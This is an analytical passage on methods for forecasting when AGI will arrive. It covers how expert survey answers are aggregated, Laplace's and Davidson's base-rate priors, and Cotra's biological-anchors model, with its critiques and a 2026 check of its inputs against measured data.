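Percentages work badly for very small probabilities. In 2023, at least half of the people asked about fixed years gave full automation of labor a 0% chance within ten years. Taken literally, 0% means that no evidence could change their minds. Presumably many of them had rounded down, but a 0% from someone who thinks in whole percentages could stand for either 1 in 200 or 1 in a million.

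A forecaster can estimate a small probability of AGI by comparing it with another rare event. If AGI by 2030 would be about as surprising as ten heads in a row from a fair coin, its probability is about 1 in 1,024, or 0.1%. If it would be only as surprising as seven heads, the probability is about 1 in 128, or 0.8%. Both look like "about zero" on a percentage scale, but the second implies a hazard eight times as high.

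The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the choice of reference event sets the range in which people look for an answer. Someone who compares AGI with lottery wins is likely to arrive at a smaller number than someone who compares it with rolls of a die, so the method can introduce the bias that the previous experiment demonstrated. Second, most events that seem comparable to AGI don't have known odds, as a coin toss does. A forecaster who says AGI by 2030 is as unlikely as some political upset needs a probability for the upset to get a number, and if that probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the AGI figure will be too.

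A forecaster who already has reasons for a figure can use such a comparison to check it. Superforecasters who gave 1% for 2030 could ask whether they meant something closer to the chance of seven heads in a row or of ten. But the comparison adds no information about AI, so feeling equally surprised by both outcomes doesn't show that the figure is right.

### Combining people's answers

The 2023 HLMI question produced 1,714 sets of answers, and fitting a gamma distribution to each set gave an arrival curve for each respondent. To get one group curve, Grace and colleagues took the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The result is the forecast of someone who thinks one of the respondents is right but has no idea which.

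A confident minority has a lot of influence on a mean. The published curve reaches 10% in 2027, earlier than the median answer from either half of the sample. The median respondent among those who gave years put the 10% point in 2028, five years ahead, and the median among those who gave probabilities was a 10% chance by 2033, ten years ahead. The mean probability for 2033 was 18%, because some respondents gave much higher figures than the rest. The average curve's "10% chance by 2027" is therefore a poor description of a typical researcher's view.

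Taking the mean of the years does not work because a few respondents gave extremely large numbers. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

Adamczewski prefers the median curve, though he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". For each milestone he examined, the median curve begins below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so it describes a group that is more certain about when the milestone will come. The choice is especially awkward for full automation of labor, because respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The mean falls between the clusters, at a probability few respondents hold, and the median can jump from one cluster to the other if a few people change their answers.

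Statisticians often recommend a different average, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. With n forecasters, the analyst multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski illustrates the effect with two pairs of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
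| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

When one forecaster's answer drops from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls noticeably. That sensitivity is an advantage only if people who write 0.1% have good grounds for it. The geometric mean also fails on survey data, because a single answer of 0% makes the group's forecast 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers and found that the ordinary mean resembles a geometric mean that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. He considers those caps far too severe, given that the survey itself asks people about 10% and 90%.

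The method is easier to use on a small number of forecasts when none of them is zero. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson fitted gamma curves to the forecasts of each member of one forecasting group and combined them by the geometric mean of odds. This gave probabilities of 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, which Atkinson described as close to the original method's result.

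Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the fitted shape parameters and the median of the fitted scale parameters, and used those two values to draw the group's gamma curve. This departed from the plan they had registered before the survey. They justified the change by citing evidence that the method gives more accurate forecasts and by noting that it is resistant to outliers. The two medians may come from different people, so the group curve need not resemble anyone's actual view.

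Their curve was steeper than the one they got by averaging probabilities, but the 50% year hardly moved. When they applied the method to the 2016 AI Impacts data, the median changed from 2061 to 2058, a small shift compared with the 17-year gap between the two types of question. The choice of average matters much more at the ends of the curve, so anyone who takes a 10% or 90% anchor from a survey should check how the analysts combined the answers.

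The uncertainty shown around a group curve is also easy to misread. The 95% confidence band around Grace and colleagues' curve shows how precisely they measured the average opinion, not how much respondents disagreed. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people replied. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. In Adamczewski's pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

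### What expert opinion can justify

A survey is good evidence of what its respondents believe, but it is evidence about AGI only to the extent that they know things the forecaster does not. AI researchers know the technology, and most have seen progress speed up during their careers. Grace and colleagues caution that this does not make them skilled forecasters and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

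The choice of experts matters too. In each AI Impacts survey up to 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America, and Zhang and colleagues found timelines 49% shorter in the same comparison. Nobody has proposed a reason why the place of someone's first degree should make them better informed about the date of AGI. A sample with a different mix of countries would have produced a different median, and careful curve-fitting would not have revealed this.

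It is also not obvious that the forecasters with the best general record should count for more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had.

Expert opinion can justify a soft anchor with a wide range around it. For HLMI in the 2023 survey, the range for the 50% year should run at least from 2040 to 2057, because the same population gave both dates in answer to equivalent questions. With a constant hazard, those dates imply a 25% and a 13% chance, respectively, of arrival by 2030. If replacing one date with the other reverses a forecast's conclusion, that conclusion depends on how AI Impacts phrased a question. The range is far wider if it includes answers about full automation of labor.

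Survey answers cannot justify a hard anchor, since respondents revise them from one survey to the next. They also give little independent support to a forecast built from other evidence. Researchers who answer "2047" have presumably considered the past record of AI, the growth in computing power and the performance of current systems. A forecaster who averages their answer with a model of computing trends counts those trends twice, and cannot tell how much they influenced the researchers' answer, because respondents give three numbers without being asked for their reasoning.

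## Taking an anchor from historical base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. For AGI, a forecaster has to take the rate from other things, such as earlier research programmes, and combine it with the fact that nobody has built AGI yet. Like a survey, this produces a year-probability anchor, but readers can see and change the inputs.

### Laplace's rule of succession

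The simplest version uses a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an observer who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of N days, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. These assumptions give a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

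For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and all of them so far have failed. After n failures, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year. Counting from 1956 to the end of 2020 gives 65 failures, so the rule puts the chance of AGI in 2021 at 1/67, or 1.5%, and the chance by the end of 2036 at about 20%.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works through this calculation but rejects it. Davidson's main objection is that the rule assigns a probability of 1/2 to the first trial. Someone who had used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and 91% within ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

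After 65 failures, the length of a trial no longer matters under Laplace's rule, since monthly trials also give about 20% for 2021 to 2036. But the failures have not fully corrected the early optimism, because the rule treats them as the only reason for doubt. People in 1956 already had grounds to expect that AGI would be hard, and a forecaster who takes those grounds into account gets a lower probability of AGI by 2036 too.

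The rule also did badly as a forecast, implying a 98.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2020. Suppose someone in 1956 had been equally confident in Laplace's rule and in a version that started at 1/300 instead of 1/2. After updating by Bayes' theorem, that person would have had less than 2% confidence in Laplace's rule by the end of 2020.

More broadly, Davidson criticizes the common argument that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about Y more. It implies that a building put up a month ago will probably be demolished in about another month. The argument fails here because it ignores what else people know about how long buildings last.

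### Davidson's formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's structure but has the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures.
- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds to f as failures come in. These are imaginary successes from before the effort began, like the imaginary sunrise.
- The start of the effort is the date from which failures count as evidence.
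- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, or some amount of research or computation.

With one virtual success, which is Laplace's own value, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(1/f + n). The chance of failing on that trial is therefore (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n). To get the chance of failing m times in a row, the forecaster multiplies m such fractions, and each denominator cancels the next numerator. Subtracting what is left from 1 gives the chance of arrival within the next m trials:

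P = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

For 2021 to 2036, n is 65 and m is 16. If f is 1/300, the chance is 16/380, or 4.2%. For the ten years after 2026, n is 71 and m is 10, which gives 10/380, or 2.6%. Most of the drop comes from having fewer years left before the end of 2036, since six more failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/365 to 1/371. (The count assumes that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2026.)

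| First-trial probability | 1956–1971, before any failures | 2021–2036 | 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The first two columns of percentages both cover 16 years, so comparing them shows how much the failures matter. The failures cut Laplace's figure from 94% to 20% but hardly change the figure for someone who started at 1/1000. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not a strong argument that AGI is far off. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have other reasons, such as a belief that it was always likely to take many centuries.

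The first-trial probability f also determines the median. With one virtual success, the median number of trials is 1/f − 1, so choosing 1/300 implies an even chance, as of 1956, of AGI within 299 years. After 71 failures, the median wait from the end of 2026 is 370 years. It would be 257 years if the hazard stayed at 1/371 a year, but in Davidson's framework the hazard falls with each further failure.

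### How much the other inputs matter

If v is the number of virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(1/f + n/v), so each failure lowers the chance more when v is small. If f is 1/100 and v is 0.1, fifty failures lower the yearly chance to 1/600. Davidson finds this far too large a drop, because fifty failures are not very surprising at 1% a year. If v is 10, a hundred failures lower it only to 1/110, which he finds too small a drop. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6% if f is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 6.4% if f is 1/100.

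The choice of start date also makes little difference when f is low. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when a human brain's worth of computing power first became affordable, raises the figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% if f is 1/300, but from 12% to 19% if f is 1/50. The second increase is larger because the later start discards 44 years of failure, which would have been surprising if f were that high.

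Someone could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. Starting the count in 5000 BC lowers the figure to 0.22%, but this assumes that AGI was as likely to appear in any year of antiquity as in 2020. Davidson instead gives earlier years less weight, based on the population, economic growth or technological progress of the time. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 trials, and the figure for 2036 is about 3%.

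Changing what counts as a trial makes more difference. A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people than a year in 2020, and calendar-year trials ignore this. Davidson's alternative trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that the field has ever put in. He derives it from a standard model of technological progress in economics:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ and φ are constants, with φ below 1. In the solution to this equation, A is proportional to a power of total researcher-years, so each 1% increase in researcher-years raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in A is equally likely to lead to AGI. This assumption suits a forecaster who does not know even the order of magnitude of the effort required.

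He gets the first-trial probability for the new kind of trial by converting the one for calendar years. He assumes that total researcher-years grow by 4.3% a year in a typical field, the average growth of the US research workforce from 1930 to 2014, and by 11% in AI. Each calendar year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years. In the formula with f at 1/300, n becomes about 161 and m about 40, which gives a probability of 40/500, or 8%. The growth rate for AI is uncertain. Estimates in his sources range from 3% to 21%, and those two rates give probabilities of 3.2% and 11%.

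The third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to train a single AI system. To convert f again, Davidson needs to equate growth in computation with growth in research. He uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

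He also has to forecast how much computation developers will use. He assumes that its price will fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that the largest training run by 2036 will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. With f at 1/300, these assumptions give 7% and 13% respectively. Repeating the calculation now would require more recent spending figures.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

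Davidson estimates f from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some way. The last column shows the formula's result for each estimate.

| Reference class | Value of f | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.7% |
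| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Below 5.6%, or below 2.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

He considers the first class the most relevant, because building AGI has been a central aim of AI research since 1956. He lists 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. But this list leaves out fields that failed or are still trying, so the true rate must be lower. His cautious estimate allows for this by assuming a 25% chance of success within a century, whereas his optimistic one assumes 50% within 50 years. He had no count of failures, so he couldn't calculate how large the correction should be.

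The second class, ambitious technologies that scientists were working on in 2020, is used to check that the reasoning doesn't prove too much. If the same reasoning gave every such technology a high chance of success, it would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that there were ten such projects and that fewer than one success every twenty years is realistic. Ten projects with a 1/100 chance each year would produce about one success a decade, so his cap of 1/100 fits that limit only if past failures have already lowered the projects' yearly chances. It is also hard to decide which projects to count, and someone who counted thirty would need a much lower cap.

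For the third class, Davidson assumes that history contains two developments with an impact comparable to AGI's, and that their likelihood in any year depends on how fast technology was advancing. The probability of a transformative development of any kind is then an upper limit on the probability of AGI. But historians identify such developments in hindsight, and he concedes that there may be none as large as AGI. Counting one instead of two would roughly halve the limit.

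The mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures had stayed open and found that about 1 in 170 unsolved ones is solved in a given year. This sample probably also has selection bias, since a conjecture proved within months may never become notable. Davidson gives this class the least weight anyway, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

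The choice of classes is also a problem, because Davidson picked these four for having usable numbers and says they are not necessarily the most relevant. His reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would point to a much lower f. He calls all his arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. For 2027 to 2036, a factor of three changes the 2.6% to between 1% and 5.6%.

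He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, having also adjusted some inputs after seeing the forecasts they produced. A forecaster choosing f today also risks counting the same evidence twice. Anyone who picks a low value because AGI has taken so long, and then enters 71 failures in the formula, has used the failures both to choose f and to update it.

(The common summary of this work contains a slip. Epoch AI, in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His figure is 1/300, and 4% is the chance by 2036 that follows from it.)

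### The published estimates

Davidson's results, published on 25 March 2021, give the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, assuming that it had not arrived by the end of 2020. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
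| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central figure for computation is higher than the 7% and 13% above because Davidson averaged those with results from other models, which use estimates of the computation in human brains and in evolution. This figure therefore depends on threshold anchors as well as base rates.

For his overall estimate, he gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%. He chose these weights by intuition, then adjusted them for how well each option fitted the absence of AGI up to 2020. This gave the 8% chance by 2036 mentioned earlier (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He set the ends of each range by choosing pessimistic or optimistic values for several inputs at once, so the ranges are not statistical confidence intervals.

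Once a forecast allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, a more optimistic f can lower the chance of AGI by a given date. Someone who put the probability of impossibility at 20% in 1956, and otherwise used calendar years with f at 1/300, should have raised it to 23% by 2020. With f at 1/10, the same person should have raised it to 67%, because decades of failure are hard to explain if AGI is possible and that easy. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% that results from f at 1/50.

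Davidson also calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The lower number is the published figure to use in late 2026. It suggests a much later arrival than the survey answers do, such as the 2042 median for HLMI.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* called the whole approach useless. The commenter could accept a sequence of trials as a rough model, but thought that the "first trial" at building AGI was not a clear-cut event and so had no sensible probability, let alone one that was informative about all later trials.

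The reply is that the reference classes justify the choice of f. Davidson asks how likely a field like AI research is to succeed within 50 or 100 years and works backwards to the f that gives that answer, so nobody has to estimate directly the chance that the researchers of 1956 would build AGI that year. A forecaster could describe the same arrival curve by its median of 299 years without mentioning a first trial. Epoch AI likewise describes the reference classes as the most important part of the framework, together with the increases that come from redefining a trial.

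The objection about later trials is stronger, because the framework does assume that every trial has the same underlying chance of success. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1997, when researchers had forty years of work to build on. Davidson tested this assumption by supposing that AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, each with its own first-trial probability, while keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. Requiring two breakthroughs raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%, because success became less likely in the early decades and more likely later. He expects other reasonable ways of varying the chance over time to change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument is not conclusive.

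That test assumes that nobody knows how many breakthroughs are still missing. If a forecaster knew that three independent breakthroughs were missing, the chance by 2036 would be only 0.8%, even with f at 1/2 for each. So the reply deals with the first trial, but the forecast still depends on reference classes that Davidson considers weak, and on ignorance about how far AI research has progressed.

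### Adding evidence about present systems

Davidson deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, how they work, how quickly they are improving and what AI researchers expect. So with calendar-year trials, his method gives a 2.6% chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 whether the best systems of 2026 can barely play chess or can write most of a company's software.

In 2021, he thought the missing evidence made his near-term figures too high, because systems then were still far from AGI. The simplest correction was to rule out the next few years, which is why he calculated the 4.6% figure. The same step is less useful now that those years have passed. A forecaster in 2026 has to ask whether current systems make AGI within ten years more or less likely than the base rate suggests, and by how much.

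Bayes' theorem gives a way to do this. The forecaster first turns the base rate into odds. With f at 1/300, a chance of 10/380 means odds of 10 to 370, or 1 to 37. The forecaster then estimates how many times more likely the present state of AI would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2036 than if it were not, and multiplies the odds by that number. If the estimate is 10, the odds become 10 to 37, or a 21% chance.

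| First-trial probability | Base rate for 2027–2036 | If the evidence favours arrival 10 to 1 | If it favours arrival 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 37% | 85% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 21% | 73% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 9% | 48% |

The base rate still matters a good deal when the evidence is moderate. Someone who thinks current systems favour arrival by 10 to 1 could end up at 9% or 37%, depending on the choice of reference class. Stronger evidence narrows the gap in relative terms. Davidson accepts that a base rate may not be worth calculating if people can measure progress directly, as engineers can when they forecast the number of transistors on a chip. There is no agreed measure of progress towards AGI, so the strength of the evidence, whether 10 to 1 or 100 to 1, is itself a judgement, and a harder one than the choice of f.

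Averaging the base rate with forecasts that use evidence about AI systems is a poor substitute for updating it on that evidence. If a model of AI progress gives 60% and the base rate is 3%, the average is about 32%, but it gives half the weight to a number that ignores everything researchers have built. The forecaster should also avoid updating on anything the base rate already includes. When trials are measured in computation, the base rate already includes the growth in computing power, so only what systems have turned out to do with that power is new evidence.

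## Anchoring on the computation a human-level system would need

A forecaster can ask how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and when a developer could afford that much, instead of asking how often ambitious research succeeds. The amount is a threshold anchor, which the forecaster converts into a date using trends in prices, spending and algorithms. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known forecast of this kind at Open Philanthropy and released it as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that many of its inputs were not yet settled. In his review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that Open Philanthropy called the report informal.

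Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to an Epoch AI summary that she commented on, she treated computation as the bottleneck because many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old but worked well only once researchers had more computing power, and because performance improved in a regular way as training runs grew.

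### Six comparisons with biology

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra could not measure the requirement directly. She took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and asked how much had gone into "training" it. There are several ways to count:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32.
- The three neural network anchors estimate the cost of training an artificial network that does as much computation per second as a brain, using the methods of 2020.
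- The genome anchor also starts from the brain's computation per second, but gives the model only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

The neural network anchors differ in their effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, while one that learns to run research projects might wait months, so each lesson takes millions of times more computation. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 essay attacking the method, quotes round figures of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 10¹³ training updates for a brain-sized model. With a horizon of nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the product is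 3 × 10³³ FLOP, about a tenth of Cotra's median for medium horizons.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Her median of 10⁴¹ FLOP works out to a few thousand FLOP per second for each ancestor over a billion years.

She also adjusted the biological figures in light of existing AI. The first estimate for the lifetime anchor implied that a system using as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing a strategy video game, had a substantial chance of being transformative. She concluded the estimate was too low and raised it.

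The table gives the results, with her assumptions about how far better algorithms would lower each requirement.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
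| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| All of these too low | – | 10% | – | – |

(The medians are Epoch AI's. Cotra's text rounds some of them differently, by up to a factor of ten.)

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Adding the weights from the top row down reaches half the total in the medium-horizon row, so the overall median is somewhere around 10³⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, which is about twelve orders of magnitude less.

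### From a requirement to a date

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to grow quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's annual output. With both trends combined, the computation developers can buy for that run grows about 1.9-fold each year after 2025.

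Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Halving the requirement every two years has the same effect on the forecast date as multiplying computation by 1.4 each year. For the medium-horizon anchor, effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows about 2.6-fold a year until spending hits its ceiling or algorithms reach their limit.

Combining the weighted requirements with these trends gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The cumulative probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities for early years were too high, since regulation or other obstacles could cause delays even when computation was affordable. She thought those for later years were too low, because researchers would probably have found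 other routes by then. By 2022, her own median had moved to 2040.

### What one order of magnitude is worth

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, raising the requirement by d orders of magnitude delays arrival by

d / log₁₀(g) years

With 2.6-fold annual growth, log₁₀(g) is 0.42, so one order of magnitude corresponds to about 2.4 years. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. The last two rates come from Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which gives 3.6-fold as the growth Cotra and Davidson expected and 10.7-fold as the growth measured since.

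| Annual growth in effective compute | Delay from 1 order of magnitude | From short to long horizon (5 orders) | From lifetime to evolution (13 orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Cotra's rates once spending stops growing) | 3.7 years | 18 years | 48 years |
| 2.6-fold (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 2.4 years | 12 years | 31 years |
| 3.6-fold (expected) | 1.8 years | 9 years | 23 years |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 1.0 year | 5 years | 13 years |

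The choice of anchor matters less when growth is faster. At the measured growth rate, someone who thinks Cotra's requirement is ten times too low would put the date only a year later. If spending levelled off and algorithms kept improving at the pace she assumed, the same disagreement would move the date by almost four years. The table assumes constant growth, which becomes less realistic over longer spans. Growth of 3.6-fold a year for 13 years would multiply physical computation alone by about 17 million.

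### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argues that computation in biology doesn't usefully constrain when AGI will arrive. One of his examples is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010 and predicted human-level AI for the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level AI did not follow.

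According to Yudkowsky, the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power, but they can't easily measure researchers' knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. Biology supplies one data point on that requirement, the amount of computing power evolution needed, but evolution's methods were unlike any engineer's.

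Yudkowsky compares computation with energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know less about that difference.

He also objects to treating new algorithms as a steady reduction in the computation needed. He estimates that Cotra's rate implies AI researchers became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, someone with 2006 methods and fifty times the computing power should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He thinks this is clearly wrong, since researchers in 2006 could not get networks with many layers to train properly, and a bigger computer would not have fixed that. Some advances allow things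 that no affordable amount of computation could achieve before. Cotra did discuss such breakthroughs, but a smooth halving time represents them poorly.

For readers who insist on biology, Yudkowsky suggests watching the movement between two "bad anchors", the cost of repeating evolution and the cost of running one brain. As knowledge improves, the true requirement should move from the first towards the second. He estimates that modern training methods had already moved it ten orders of magnitude, but he doesn't think this movement can be timed either. (He also suspected that adjustable inputs had helped the report land on the traditional guess of thirty years away.)

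### Replies: a bound rather than a prediction

Cotra had considered that developers might take a different route. She argued that once they could afford to train one enormous model, they would do that or something cheaper. On this view, the calculation gives a rough latest date. She still used it as a central estimate because she thought obstacles it left out could cause about as much delay as cheaper methods would save.

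Yudkowsky replies that the enormous model sets an upper limit on the computation needed only if it would work. In 2021 he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. But this weakens his claim that Cotra's dates were predictably too late. If her route might fail at any scale, the true requirement could be higher than her estimate as well as lower. He raises this problem in his dialogue and concedes that it has some merit. He then relies on two separate claims, that the biological estimate provides very little information about timing and that his own view of AI implies earlier dates.

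In his December 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky defended the report as a way of bounding the date of transformative AI. He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build it by the brute-force method in the model, and that the model left out important factors such as training data. But he thought the model showed that developers could probably afford even some absurdly large training runs by 2060, and as much computation as the evolution anchor requires by 2100. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and significantly surprised if it had not arrived by 2100.

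Those reactions produced the figures from which Epoch AI drew its curve, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky normally translates mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof. He could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75% for 2060. Karnofsky thus used his own sense of surprise to turn the report's threshold anchors into year-probability anchors, which added a good deal of uncertainty.

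He also answered the comparison with electricity. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as its useful power consumption rose, and had reached insect-like abilities at roughly the power an insect uses. He thinks AI has this kind of record with computation but not with electricity. This is the better reply to Yudkowsky because it identifies evidence that would make a biological comparison informative. Yudkowsky uses the same kind of evidence against the comparison, arguing that if engineers needed only as much computation as evolution did, the supercomputers of Moravec's day should have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility.

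Karnofsky's argument is most convincing for late dates. Even for those dates, the evolution anchor counts only what neurons computed, and a developer repeating evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. An upper limit on computation also can't be used to predict how soon a method that needs less computation could appear. Cotra reserved a 10% probability for all the anchors being too low, but no corresponding share for all of them being too high. Yudkowsky is confident that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses, partly because chips can perform far more sequential steps per second than neurons, which rarely fire more than 200 times a second.

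### How the inputs turned out

In his February 2026 retrospective, Alexander checked Cotra's growth assumptions against five years of data. He relied on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared those assumptions, and Davidson's similar ones, with figures from Epoch AI.

Cotra's broadest prediction, that AI would improve mainly through more computation, held up. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. She left out the growing length of training runs, which also increased the computation used to train each model. The large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which she and Davidson put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI measured at about 200%.

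Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was OpenAI's image-recognition study, which Davidson also used. It found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years, reasoning that researchers would improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on whatever skills transformative AI would require. Alexander says later research suggested the opposite, because easy tasks leave less room for improvement than the hardest ones. Keeping the 16-month figure would not have been enough to correct the forecast, since it implies that efficiency grows by only 68% a year.

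A rough calculation separates the two errors. If effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year and algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, physical computation contributed a factor of about 2.8. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 if one or both inputs are corrected.

| Inputs | Physical computation, per year | Algorithms, per year | Time to cross the gap |
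|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 22 years |
| Computation corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 18 years |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 13 years |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 12 years |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms moves the date about nine years earlier, and correcting only the figure for computation moves it about four. The first row gives 2042, earlier than Cotra's 2052, because it ignores her limits on prices, spending and algorithms. Those limits need revising too. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, then in 2026 they reach the 1,000-fold reduction she allowed for the medium-horizon anchor. Keeping that limit while using the corrected rates puts the medium-horizon date at 2035 instead of 2031.

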